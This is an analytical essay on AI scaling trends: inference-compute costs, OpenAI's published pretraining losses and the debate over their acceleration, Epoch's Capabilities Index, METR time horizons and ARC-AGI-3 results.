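At p = 10%, ten attempts give a 65% chance of at least one success. Problems in a benchmark vary widely in difficulty, which is one reason scores often rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute. For example, a quarter of the problems might have a p of 10%, a quarter 1%, a quarter 0.1% and a quarter 0.01%.

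| Attempts per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 43% |
| 1,000 | 68% |
| 10,000 | 91% |

After a slower start, each tenfold increase in attempts makes another group of problems solvable and adds roughly 25 points. The first 16 points take nine additional attempts per problem, and the last 23 take 9,000.

Real checkers are rarely perfect. Without a checker, a developer can have the model answer many times and take the most common answer. This works if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one. If the model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, sampling more answers makes the wrong one more likely to be chosen.

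### The cost of one more point

Developers now let customers choose how much reasoning to buy, usually through an "effort" setting. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, published a new version of its Intelligence Index, which combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the index at its lowest effort setting, at an average cost of $0.98 per task, and 58 at its highest, at $10.04. Even the lowest setting involves some reasoning, because customers can't switch the model's thinking off (Help Net Security, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI*, 2026).

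The extra 23 points cost $9.06, or 39 cents each on average. But if the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of cost, each point raises the cost by about 10.6%. The step from 35 to 36 then costs about 10 cents and the step from 57 to 58 about 97 cents. Every doubling of cost buys about seven points, so the model would score 42 at $1.96, 49 at $3.92 and 56 at $7.84. (Only the two ends are measured results.)

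In practice the curve may flatten sooner. Artificial Analysis also rates models on AA-Briefcase, a set of long office tasks, using Elo ratings like those in chess. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives the ratings for that model, and The Decoder, a technology news site, gives the cost at each of the top three settings.

| Effort setting | Elo rating | Cost per task | Cost of each extra Elo point |
|---|---|---|---|
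| High | 1606 | $10.41 | |
| Extra high | 1693 | $14.26 | 4 cents |
| Maximum | 1720 | $17.79 | 13 cents |

If the rating followed the logarithm of cost, the last step would have added about 61 points instead of 27.

How much reasoning helps also depends on the test. When the October index replaced several older evaluations with harder ones, the gap between the lowest and highest settings of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol doubled from 10 to 20 points. On a difficult set of exam questions in the new index, Opus 5.5 at maximum effort got 78% of the reasoning questions right but only 58% of the knowledge questions. GPT-6 Astra got 78% and 50%. This makes sense because a model can work out a proof by writing for longer but can't recover a fact it never learned, though the two kinds of question may not be equally hard to begin with.

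### Why some models gain more from extra time

Agents can use far more compute than a model answering one question. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what agents gain from this extra compute. The study covers ten models and 71 research and engineering tasks in ten categories, such as speeding up GPU code and writing formal proofs. At several points in a run, it records the best verified score the model has reached so far.

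Between the first and last intervals compared, the average score rose from 38.3 to 44.9, while agents used 2.5 to 3 times as much of their allotted time. Over the same period, the share of models still improving on a given task fell from 83% to 48%. The average kept rising because a shrinking group of models kept improving.

A model's early score doesn't show how much it will gain from more time. In formal mathematics, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had similar early scores and then diverged. In one category of system optimisation, three models had made at least 91% of their measured gains by 60% of the time limit, while GLM 5.2 had made 71.5%.

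The researchers describe this with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Each doubling of computation multiplies the odds by 2^κ, where κ depends on the model and the category. If κ is 0.3, a doubling multiplies the odds by 1.23, which raises a score of 50% to 55% but a score of 90% only to about 92%.

When fitted to the early part of each run, the formula predicted the rest with an average error of 2.31 points, a modest improvement on the 3.10 from assuming that scores stopped rising. The more practical result is a rule for stopping runs that are unlikely to improve enough to justify continuing. In simulations on recorded runs, the rule saved about a third of the running time and lost only 2.4% of the score on one benchmark and 3.3% on the other.

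### Ord's case against easy gains

The philosopher Toby Ord has written a series of essays on what AI developers get for their compute. He accepts that gains have been steady but points out that they require exponentially growing inputs. He expects a noticeable slowdown from 2027.

His main objection to inference scaling is its cost. A leaderboard that ranks models by score alone can show steady progress while the cost per answer rises steeply. There is some evidence of this. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 scored six points more than Sonnet 4.6 at maximum effort, but used about 40% more output tokens per task and, on office work, about three times as many turns. Part of the gain therefore came from using more compute per task, but nobody has measured how much.

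Ord also thinks much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from increases that add little to total training compute, and that developers can run out of such increases. According to Khatri and colleagues, DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute, for R1-Zero, an experimental sibling of R1. Starting from that share, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute by only about a third. The next tenfold increase multiplies the total by about 3.5, and each one after that multiplies it by nearly ten.

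Leading developers have already used some of that stock. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from OpenAI's o1 to o3, and by a similar factor from xAI's Grok 3 to Grok 4. Ord estimated that developers had room for about one more tenfold increase before reinforcement learning compute matched pretraining compute. He thought they could afford another after that, because OpenAI had already paid for a pretraining run of that size with GPT-4.5. If he is right, a slowdown would come after another hundredfold increase, with room for considerable progress before then.

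Third, Ord argues that reinforcement learning works mainly on tasks that have checkable results and that the industry cares enough about to train on. Benchmarks tend to measure the same tasks, so he thinks scores are now a less reliable guide to everything else a model does. The fall in factual recall from the Allen Institute's older model to Olmo 3.1 Think fits this worry. Checkable tasks probably benefit most from reasoning, but it also helps on some work that has no single right answer. On AA-Briefcase, which takes the quality of analysis and presentation into account, Opus 5 gained 250 Elo points between medium and maximum effort.

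### Prices fall, but not at the frontier

The best reply to the cost argument is that a given level of performance soon gets cheaper. On AA-Briefcase, Opus 5 at high effort beat Claude Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model, at less than half the cost per task ($10.41 against $22.30). On the October index, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 55 at $1.27 per task. Opus 5.5 scored three points higher but cost about eight times as much, and GPT-6 Astra scored two points higher but cost about five times as much.

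Some of the saving comes from models that need fewer tokens. Help Net Security reports that Opus 5.5 audited and fixed a codebase of 200,000 lines in under three hours, while Opus 5 took more than 20 hours and used 2.5 times as many tokens. This was a single test by an early user, so the result may not be typical.

The price per token can be a poor guide to these savings. OpenAI doubled the price per token when it released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, but Artificial Analysis found that the model used about 40% fewer tokens than GPT-5.4, so running its whole index cost only about 20% more. At medium effort, GPT-5.5 also matched Claude Opus 4.7 at maximum effort for a quarter of the cost. Both models were on sale at the same time, so that gap reflects differences between the companies, including their profit margins, rather than a fall in price over time.

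Better hardware cuts costs even if the models stay the same. The 1.4-fold yearly gain in arithmetic per dollar and the latest 1.8-fold gain in agent work per unit of arithmetic would make agent work about 2.5 times cheaper each year. At that rate, a setting that now costs ten times as much as the cheapest one would fall to the cheapest one's current price in two and a half years. Better models should shorten that time, but the estimate is rough because the two figures are based on different kinds of arithmetic.

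Meanwhile, the best available score has become more expensive to get. Running the index on Claude Opus 4.6 cost $2,486 in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 takes the top spot on Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The model used twice as many output tokens as its predecessor. By April, the cost was about $4,800 for Opus 4.7 at maximum effort, apparently on the same version of the index. In September, it was $8,708 for Opus 5.5, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)*, but the tests had changed by then, which may account for some of the increase.

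Falling prices are therefore only a partial reply to Ord's argument. They let customers who wait afford an ability that was once expensive, but they don't make the next level of ability cheap to reach. Developers have spent much of the savings on longer reasoning.

Whether the higher bills matter depends on what the work is worth. If a model can finish tasks that would take a person twice as long, each finished task saves twice as much pay at a fixed hourly wage. If the compute bill for each task more than doubles, it takes up a larger share of that saving. Pay is a crude measure of value, though. A customer who needs a proof or a security audit that the cheaper setting can't produce may be willing to pay ten times the price.

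### Was the move to reasoning a leap?

Spending compute on reasoning has brought a leap in accuracy on problems with checkable answers. Olmo 3.1 Think scored 77 points more on AIME 2025 than the Allen Institute's older model of the same size. Epoch AI's trend for hard mathematics problems works out at about 12 points a year if pretraining compute grows fivefold annually. At that rate, the same rise would have taken more than six years. The comparison is rough, since the tests differ and the newer model also had better pretraining data. The gain was a leap for the institute but not for the field, because OpenAI and DeepSeek had released reasoning models earlier.

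A new method caused the leap. On Epoch AI's trend, 3.75% more pretraining compute would add about a quarter of a point on hard mathematics. DeepSeek used that much compute for reinforcement learning instead and got a model that could work through problems at length. The reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, which would be about four days on a cluster the size of the one that trained Olmo 3.

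Hardware still mattered in two ways. Years of larger pretraining runs had produced models that solved hard problems often enough for reinforcement learning to improve them, and giving long answers to millions of people takes many chips. Developers have since scaled up both uses, and the gains now follow curves that researchers can partly predict. But no one could have predicted from chip purchases alone when the method would arrive, because developers could afford that much reinforcement learning for years before they knew how to use it.

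## Has training on more compute stopped paying off?

The first reasoning models arrived in late 2024, at about the same time as reports that pretraining had stalled. If the reports were right, the claim of steady accuracy gains was doubtful, because bigger training runs would no longer produce better models for reinforcement learning to build on. The leading developers kept their losses secret, so outsiders had little data to check the reports against until OpenAI published the losses of 13 models in November 2026.

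### The reports of 2024

Employees of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic told several publications that their companies' next models were falling short of expectations. According to *Next-Gen Models Show Limited Gains*, a summary of the reports from the time, OpenAI's model, Orion, had matched GPT-4 a quarter of the way through training, but by the end its lead over GPT-4 was far smaller than GPT-4's lead over GPT-3. Google's next Gemini was improving more slowly than expected despite more data and computing power. Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus, its largest model, and people inside the company said its performance didn't justify its size and cost.

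The article partly blamed a shortage of good text. OpenAI had trained Orion partly on synthetic text, but this had not made up for the shortage because the model came out too similar to its predecessors.

A smaller gain than last time is not evidence that scaling has failed. GPT-4 took roughly a hundred times the compute of GPT-3, and by Hoffmann's formula, a hundredfold increase removes about 51% of the reducible loss. If Orion then used ten times as much compute as GPT-4, it would remove 30% of what was left, or about 15% of the original. Orion's gain would be less than a third of GPT-4's even if the scaling law held exactly. The employees may have been comparing Orion with a more careful internal prediction, but the comparison with GPT-3 and GPT-4 that reached the press can't show whether the scaling law has failed.

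SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, disputed the reports. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounts SemiAnalysis's claim that Anthropic had finished Claude 3.5 Opus and that the model had improved as much as its scale implied. According to SemiAnalysis, Anthropic kept the model in-house to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to help score Sonnet's answers. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet, so a company that could move most of a large model's ability into a smaller one had little commercial reason to sell the large one.

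Both accounts relied on information that outsiders couldn't verify. The companies' leaders had a stake in the answer, and they didn't agree either. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that there was no wall. Dario Amodei of Anthropic saw no sign of levelling off but said progress could stop at any time. Ilya Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found another lab, thought the age of scaling had given way to an age of discovery, in which it mattered more to scale the right thing.

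### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believed OpenAI considered it worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models. GPT-5 followed that summer. Epoch AI estimated that it used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5, whereas each earlier GPT generation had been about a hundred times larger than the one before.

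The break could mean either that OpenAI had found larger training runs were no longer worthwhile, or that it lacked the chips for them and had found a way to use its existing chips that took less compute.

A shortage of chips limited how far OpenAI could scale training. SemiAnalysis reported that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days. A run a hundred times larger would need 2.5 million A100s for the same period, or roughly 800,000 H100s. You estimated that OpenAI had only around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. Even a smaller run of 10^27 FLOP would have tied up about half of them for three months, when the company also needed chips to serve its customers and run experiments. You said such a run "would be pretty irresponsible".

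DeepSeek's R1 showed that reinforcement learning could offer large gains for a small fraction of the cost of pretraining. A company in OpenAI's position would have chosen the cheaper method first even if pretraining still worked, so GPT-5's smaller compute budget is weak evidence that pretraining gains had stalled.

The old pattern was also unsustainable. Making models a hundred times larger every two years requires compute to grow tenfold a year. Doing so every three years requires almost fivefold growth a year, which is about the recent rate for frontier language models. Epoch AI's researchers expected GPT-6 to use more pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Transformer concluded that the scaling of pretraining had paused rather than ended.

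### OpenAI publishes its losses

The best evidence comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It gives the loss of 13 base models, which have been pretrained but haven't had most of the training that shapes them for use. OpenAI tested them on code from its own codebase that it had held out of training. Pachocki wanted developers to use the measure for safety, by agreeing not to go below a certain loss until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models.

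The table shows the rounded figures that Pachocki quotes. It places three other models using Mowshowitz's description of their positions on the chart in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026). The third column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model assigned to the correct tokens.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Typical probability of the correct token |
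|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (2022) | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | similar to GPT-5.5 | |
| GPT-5.2 (late 2025) | little different from GPT-4 | |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | similar to GPT-4.5 | |
| Model that began solving open mathematics problems | about 0.76 | 47% |

These losses are much lower than the floor of 1.69 or 1.82 that Hoffmann's formula gives for general text, because code is more predictable than ordinary prose.

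The evidence gives both sides of the earlier dispute some support. OpenAI's released models did stall, since GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and has nearly the same loss. Mowshowitz concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and reasoning. But GPT-4.5 was an exception, because it was the one model for which OpenAI had greatly scaled up pretraining. Its loss was about the same as that of a model OpenAI released 14 months later. The extra compute had lowered the loss, and the people who were disappointed in GPT-4.5 were judging it on something other than loss.

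GPT-4.5 suggests that lower loss doesn't always mean greater ability. It was unusually good at predicting OpenAI's code, but OpenAI reportedly thought it was worse at coding than a smaller competitor. Predicting the next token of a finished program is different from writing a working program, and reinforcement learning mainly improves the writing.

The losses have since fallen well below GPT-4.5's level. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, took the chart as confirming that pretraining had never stopped working and had only become less fashionable than reinforcement learning. In December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time. (Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was the first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper.) Since losses fell at two companies, on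 different models, the decline is hard to dismiss as a peculiarity of OpenAI's code.

### A sevenfold acceleration?

Two days after OpenAI's post, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) published *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR. They fitted two straight lines, meeting at a breakpoint, to loss against release date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest model, which is internal, out of the fit.

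The typical probability of the correct token rises each year, in relative terms, by about 2% at the slower rate and about 17% at the faster rate. If the faster rate lasted, it would clearly be an acceleration as defined at the start, and would count against the accuracy claim because the gains would be too large to be steady.

But the figure of seven depends heavily on the period before the break. The loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which would have taken more than three and a half years at 0.022 a year. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, so the fall took 15 months at most, a rate of at least 0.06 a year. The first line therefore averages a rapid fall with a long, almost flat stretch. The pace in 2026 is at most two and a half times that of the rapid fall. If the right date for GPT-3.5 is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, the loss fell faster between the two models than it has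 in 2026.

Since GPT-4, the loss has fallen from 0.91 to about 0.76 in a little over three and a half years. That averages roughly 0.04 a year, which is between METR's two rates. The chart most resembles a fall, a pause and another fall, and the second fall has lasted less than a year. A few more models could make the second fall look like either a new trend or a single step.

### What could distort the curve

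Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord is concerned that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible. Measurement could distort the curve in several ways, not all in the same direction.

One involves the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the chart may not correct for this. The new tokenizer has a larger vocabulary, so it tends to cut the same text into fewer, longer tokens. Suppose a file takes 1,000 tokens with the old tokenizer and 950 with the new one. At GPT-4's loss of 0.91 per token, the file's total loss is 910. A model that predicts the file equally well with the new tokenizer has the same total loss over 950 tokens, or 0.96 per token. Its loss would look about 0.05 worse, equal to more than two years of progress at METR's slower rate.

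An uncorrected change of this kind would hide real improvement after GPT-4, making the flat stretch look flatter than it was and exaggerating the contrast with 2026. It couldn't explain the recent fall unless OpenAI also switched to shorter tokens in 2026. Measuring loss per byte of text instead of per token, as Roberts and colleagues did in their work on synthetic data, avoids the problem.

According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI acknowledges that the test uses only a small amount of held-out text. But every model is tested on the same text, so its quirks affect all of them to some extent. A fall of 0.15 is therefore less likely to be noise than the slight difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

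It matters more that the text is all code. A developer who trains a model on a larger share of code will get a lower loss on code, even if the model improves less at everything else. OpenAI acknowledges a similar problem with GPT-2 and GPT-3, which trained on so little code that their losses on it would be a poor guide to their general ability. Developers have since put great effort into making models better at coding. Some of the fall in loss in 2026 could therefore reflect a change in OpenAI's training data, and a second series of losses, measured on general text, would show how much.

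The dates are also imperfect because they mark when a company released a model, not when it trained it. If SemiAnalysis was right about Claude 3.5 Opus, a company can keep a strong model internal for months or never release it. Companies also build several products on one pretrained model. OpenAI had reached GPT-5.5's level of loss with GPT-4.5 by February 2025, so a chart of the lowest loss achieved to date would move part of the 2026 improvement back by more than a year.

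Other objections apply more to Pachocki's proposal for limits than to the trend. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief thinks scores from different laboratories aren't directly comparable. Pachocki concedes this, but it doesn't affect a comparison among OpenAI's own models. Researchers at Google DeepMind objected that a low score doesn't prove that a model is accurate, which is fair, since a model can predict text well and still state falsehoods.

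### Why the loss began to fall faster

OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to the automation of its own work. Pachocki says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of the most recent models. OpenAI has the best view of the causes, but it doesn't say how much of the acceleration came from research and how much from compute, and the forecast depends on that split.

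In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes an ordinary explanation for the timing. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. During those two years, OpenAI had reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining while its stock of chips kept growing. gw suggests that once OpenAI solved this problem, it could apply the accumulated research and use its hardware's unused potential in quick succession. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2. A very large training run takes three or four months by most outside estimates, so there was time for at least one more such run.

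gw doesn't claim that this is certainly right, only that it is the explanation other theories have to beat, and criticises METR for leaving it out. It fits the pattern well. A company that falls behind its own trend for two years and then catches up will produce a flat line followed by a steep one, even if the underlying rate of progress never changed. The theory also makes a prediction. Once OpenAI has used up the backlog, the loss should fall more slowly again. If AI systems were driving the acceleration by doing more of the research, it should continue or grow stronger.

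Ordinary scaling could plausibly explain the size of the total improvement. The table estimates how much more compute than GPT-4 used a model would need to lower the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 with the same data and methods, based on the exponent of 0.154 from Hoffmann's constants. The estimate depends on the irreducible loss on OpenAI's code, which Pachocki says is unknown, so the table shows results for three possible values.

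| Assumed irreducible loss | Share of the reducible loss removed | Compute needed, relative to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 25% | about 6 times |
| 0.5 | 37% | about 19 times |
| 0.6 | 48% | about 73 times |

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 in 2025 took 25 times as much compute as training GPT-4. If the floor is 0.5 or lower, a run of that size could have produced the whole fall without better methods. The exponent comes from different models and general text, so these figures are only illustrative. Still, they suggest that the gap between GPT-4 and the newest models is unremarkable, but that the timing needs explaining.

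Yet methods did improve, so the compute actually used could have been smaller. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested how much public improvements helped by combining model designs and datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025. They trained small models on up to 10^19 FLOP and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data raised scores as much as a 12-fold increase in compute would have, and better model designs as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

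These gains might not carry over to the largest models. Patel and Han point out that a small model can't learn everything in its training data, so careful filtering helps it more. They also think better designs were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that a small experiment can't measure. Even so, their results show that better data can greatly improve pretraining on the same chips.

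Figures for each model's training compute would do the most to settle this question. Raschka has asked for the same chart with training FLOP in place of dates. If the 2026 models lay on the curve through GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, extra compute would explain their lower losses. If they lay well below it, better data or methods would explain much of the improvement. OpenAI has not published these figures, so nobody outside the company can attribute the steeper line to hardware, let alone to Nvidia's.

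The chart is better evidence on the narrower question of whether pretraining stopped working. The loss was nearly flat while OpenAI was releasing models without a large increase in pretraining, and it fell for the one much larger model OpenAI released. It fell again in 2026, which OpenAI attributes to long-term investments in research and compute. Nothing in this sequence suggests that more compute had stopped helping.

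### Abilities that appeared below a certain loss

Pachocki makes the bolder claim that lower losses bring new abilities. GPT-3.5, with a loss of about 0.99, could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make good use of step-by-step reasoning, which researchers later developed into reasoning models. Models with losses below 0.8 showed abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics that he describes as transformative.

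His main example is mathematics. For more than a year, OpenAI had been giving its models problems that no mathematician had solved. When it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, the model began solving them one after another. Pachocki stresses that it was "not at all clear a priori" which abilities would appear at which loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, remarked in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes that nobody had predicted the loss at which each ability would appear.

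If this is right, steady improvement in the loss is no reason to expect steady improvement in what models can do, so the third part of the forecast doesn't follow from the second. A drop in loss from 0.80 to 0.76 raises the typical probability of the correct token only from 45% to 47%, yet over that drop a model would go from failing at research problems in mathematics to solving them. The earlier finding that some exam scores began to rise only below a certain loss makes such thresholds more believable, although it came from much easier tasks.

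The evidence for precise thresholds is weaker than the evidence for sudden abilities. Pachocki matched abilities to losses after the fact, using one company's models and one set of code. The model that began to solve open problems may also have had better post-training or more time to reason than the one it replaced. Neither would show up in the loss. He acknowledges that chain-of-thought reasoning greatly increases ability without reducing perplexity. He doesn't report how many problems OpenAI tried or how many the earlier models solved.

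Loss can't be the whole explanation. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, but GPT-5.2 benefited from almost three years of work on post-training and reasoning. At most, a low enough loss makes an ability possible, and developers still have to find a way to make it usable. They took well over a year to turn GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning into the first reasoning models. When users see a new ability therefore depends on the loss at which it becomes possible and on when developers find a method to make it usable, both of which are uncertain.

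By the standard set at the beginning, a newly possible task is evidence of a leap only if it is important and someone named both the task and a success rate in advance. Open mathematics problems are important, and OpenAI chose them as a test long before its models could solve them. That early choice makes the case stronger than most claims of a sudden ability, though it is incomplete without a success rate.

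Pachocki expects more abilities of this kind when losses reach about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. Starting from a loss of 0.76, OpenAI would reach that range in about five or six months at METR's faster rate, or roughly three years at the slower rate.

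## Have measured capabilities risen steadily or in jumps?

Pachocki matched OpenAI's losses to new abilities after the fact. Testing the abilities is a more direct way to look for leaps. Models soon score near the maximum on any single test, so the longest records come from measures that combine many tests or tasks.

### One scale from 41 benchmarks

Epoch AI combines results from 41 benchmarks into its Capabilities Index (ECI). It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. In the standard version, a model of capability C should score

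1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

on a benchmark of difficulty D, where a sets how sharply scores rise. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The fit estimates every C, D and a together, so an old, easy test and a new, hard one end up on the same scale as long as enough models have taken both.

Two results listed by Epoch AI show roughly how much a benchmark score changes with each ECI point. GPT-5 nano, with an ECI of 138.8, solved 8% of an early version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. GPT-5 mini, with an ECI of 142.0, solved 19%. On a curve through those two results, five more ECI points would raise a score of 19% to 53%, but a score of 90% only to 98%.

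Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest ECI score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI. Models without reasoning gained 6 points a year. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, used data to December 2025 and found that growth sped up by 90% in April 2024, to about 15 points a year, which implies an earlier pace of about 8. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, progress has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

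The index therefore accelerated in 2024, and it has risen steadily at the faster rate for two years, across many models. A forecast in early 2024 based on the old rate would have underestimated the pace of progress by almost a factor of two.

The acceleration may be narrower than an index of general capability suggests. Epoch AI found acceleration on three metrics, all weighted towards programming and mathematics, where software can check the answers and developers have concentrated reinforcement learning. It found none on WeirdML V2, a test of unusual machine-learning problems that gives models no outside tools. But only about a year of WeirdML data predates reasoning models, so Epoch AI could have missed a modest acceleration.

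### How early was Claude Fable 5.2?

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored a record 174. The previous record was 169, set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which was released on 3 September. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain should take 4.3 months. This one took 2.2 months, so Fable 5.2 was about two months early.

Measuring from Astra probably understates how far Fable 5.2 is above the trend, because Astra was itself above it. A line rising 14 points a year from o1-mini, which scored 136.6 in September 2024, reaches 166.9 by the day of Fable 5.2's release. A line rising at the same rate from o1, which scored 142.7 that December, reaches 169.2. Fable 5.2 is 7.1 points above the first line, or about six months ahead, and 4.8 points above the second, or about four months ahead. Bogaart and colleagues also place it above the trend from before Astra, but warn that it is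 a single data point.

Epoch AI had just switched the index from a frequentist method to a Bayesian one, which estimates a range of plausible scores for each model. Scores of models stronger than GPT-4 moved by about one point on average, or less than a month of progress, and Astra scored 169 in both October and November. The change of method therefore can't explain a five-point gain, though it adds about a month of uncertainty to comparisons with the scores from 2024.

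Noise is also an unlikely explanation. Under the new method, Astra is 99% likely to be more capable than Claude Fable 5.1, which trailed it by three points in October. A five-point lead should be at least as certain if Fable 5.2 took a similar range of tests.

Fable's lead of four to six months is a noticeable but small surprise, because traders on the prediction market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* on Manifold already considered 170–175 the most likely range in April. It could also be the start of another acceleration. Under AI Impacts' rule of waiting for two surprises in a row, the scores of later models such as GPT-6.2 Astra matter more than the exact size of Fable's lead.

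Lewis (2026) raises a more basic objection to all these calculations. *General capability* argues that no existing measure of AI has an interval scale, on which each extra unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same rise in temperature. Without such a scale, nobody can strictly call one model's gain larger than another's. Each ECI point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a constant factor, so if Epoch AI reported those odds directly, the straight line would become an exponential curve. Converting points into months makes the gap easier to understand, but it still relies on extending a straight line on a scale that someone chose.

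### The length of tasks

METR's time horizon has a more natural unit, the time a task takes a person. METR times skilled people on each of a large set of software tasks, has a model attempt the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve to the model's success rate against the logarithm of the human time. The time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

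| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 (tested) | at least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from the January 2026 release of Time Horizon 1.1, for which METR (2026) increased the number of long tasks from 14 to 31. A correction in March lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. On the January figures, the horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019 (3.6-fold growth a year) but every 89 days since the start of 2024 (17-fold growth a year). Later estimates settled at about four months per doubling, or eightfold growth a year, which is still clearly an acceleration.

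Part of the faster growth in time horizons since 2024 could come from measuring tasks by how long they take people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models moved through this easier range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so a doubling time calculated from 2024 onwards includes some of that easier progress. The rise from one hour to twelve was in the harder range, so this effect doesn't explain it.

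The suite can no longer show whether the newest models are on trend. Once a model completes most of the tasks, it fails too few to pin down the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, adds that the human times for the longest tasks are often guesses. She gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The lower end would mean no progress since Opus 4.5, which was released two and a half months earlier and had the same horizon. The upper end would mean 3.6 doublings, which at four months each would put the model a year ahead of trend. The central estimate of 12 hours puts it about two months ahead. A measure this uncertain could miss a large leap or falsely indicate one. METR treats anything above 16 hours as unreliable.

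METR responded on 20 November with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which evaluates public models on work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review, the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. In one test, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

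The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised by the failures. The results matter for the forecast because the original suite left out this kind of work. The suite's exponential trend is based on tasks that a program can grade, and it could continue for years without indicating when a model will be able to design a good experiment.

### Tests that went from nearly zero to nearly full

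ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into small, unfamiliar games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the highest score by a leading model was 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% on 3 September.

That is a huge change in about six months, but there is no earlier trend to compare it with. The test's designers looked for problems that models at the time failed, so the first score was bound to be low. The S-shaped curve also makes the middle of the climb look more abrupt. Measured by odds, the best score rose by a factor of about 2.5 to 3 a month from March to July and 2.7 a month from July to September. Three results are too few to establish a trend, but they show no sudden jump within the climb.

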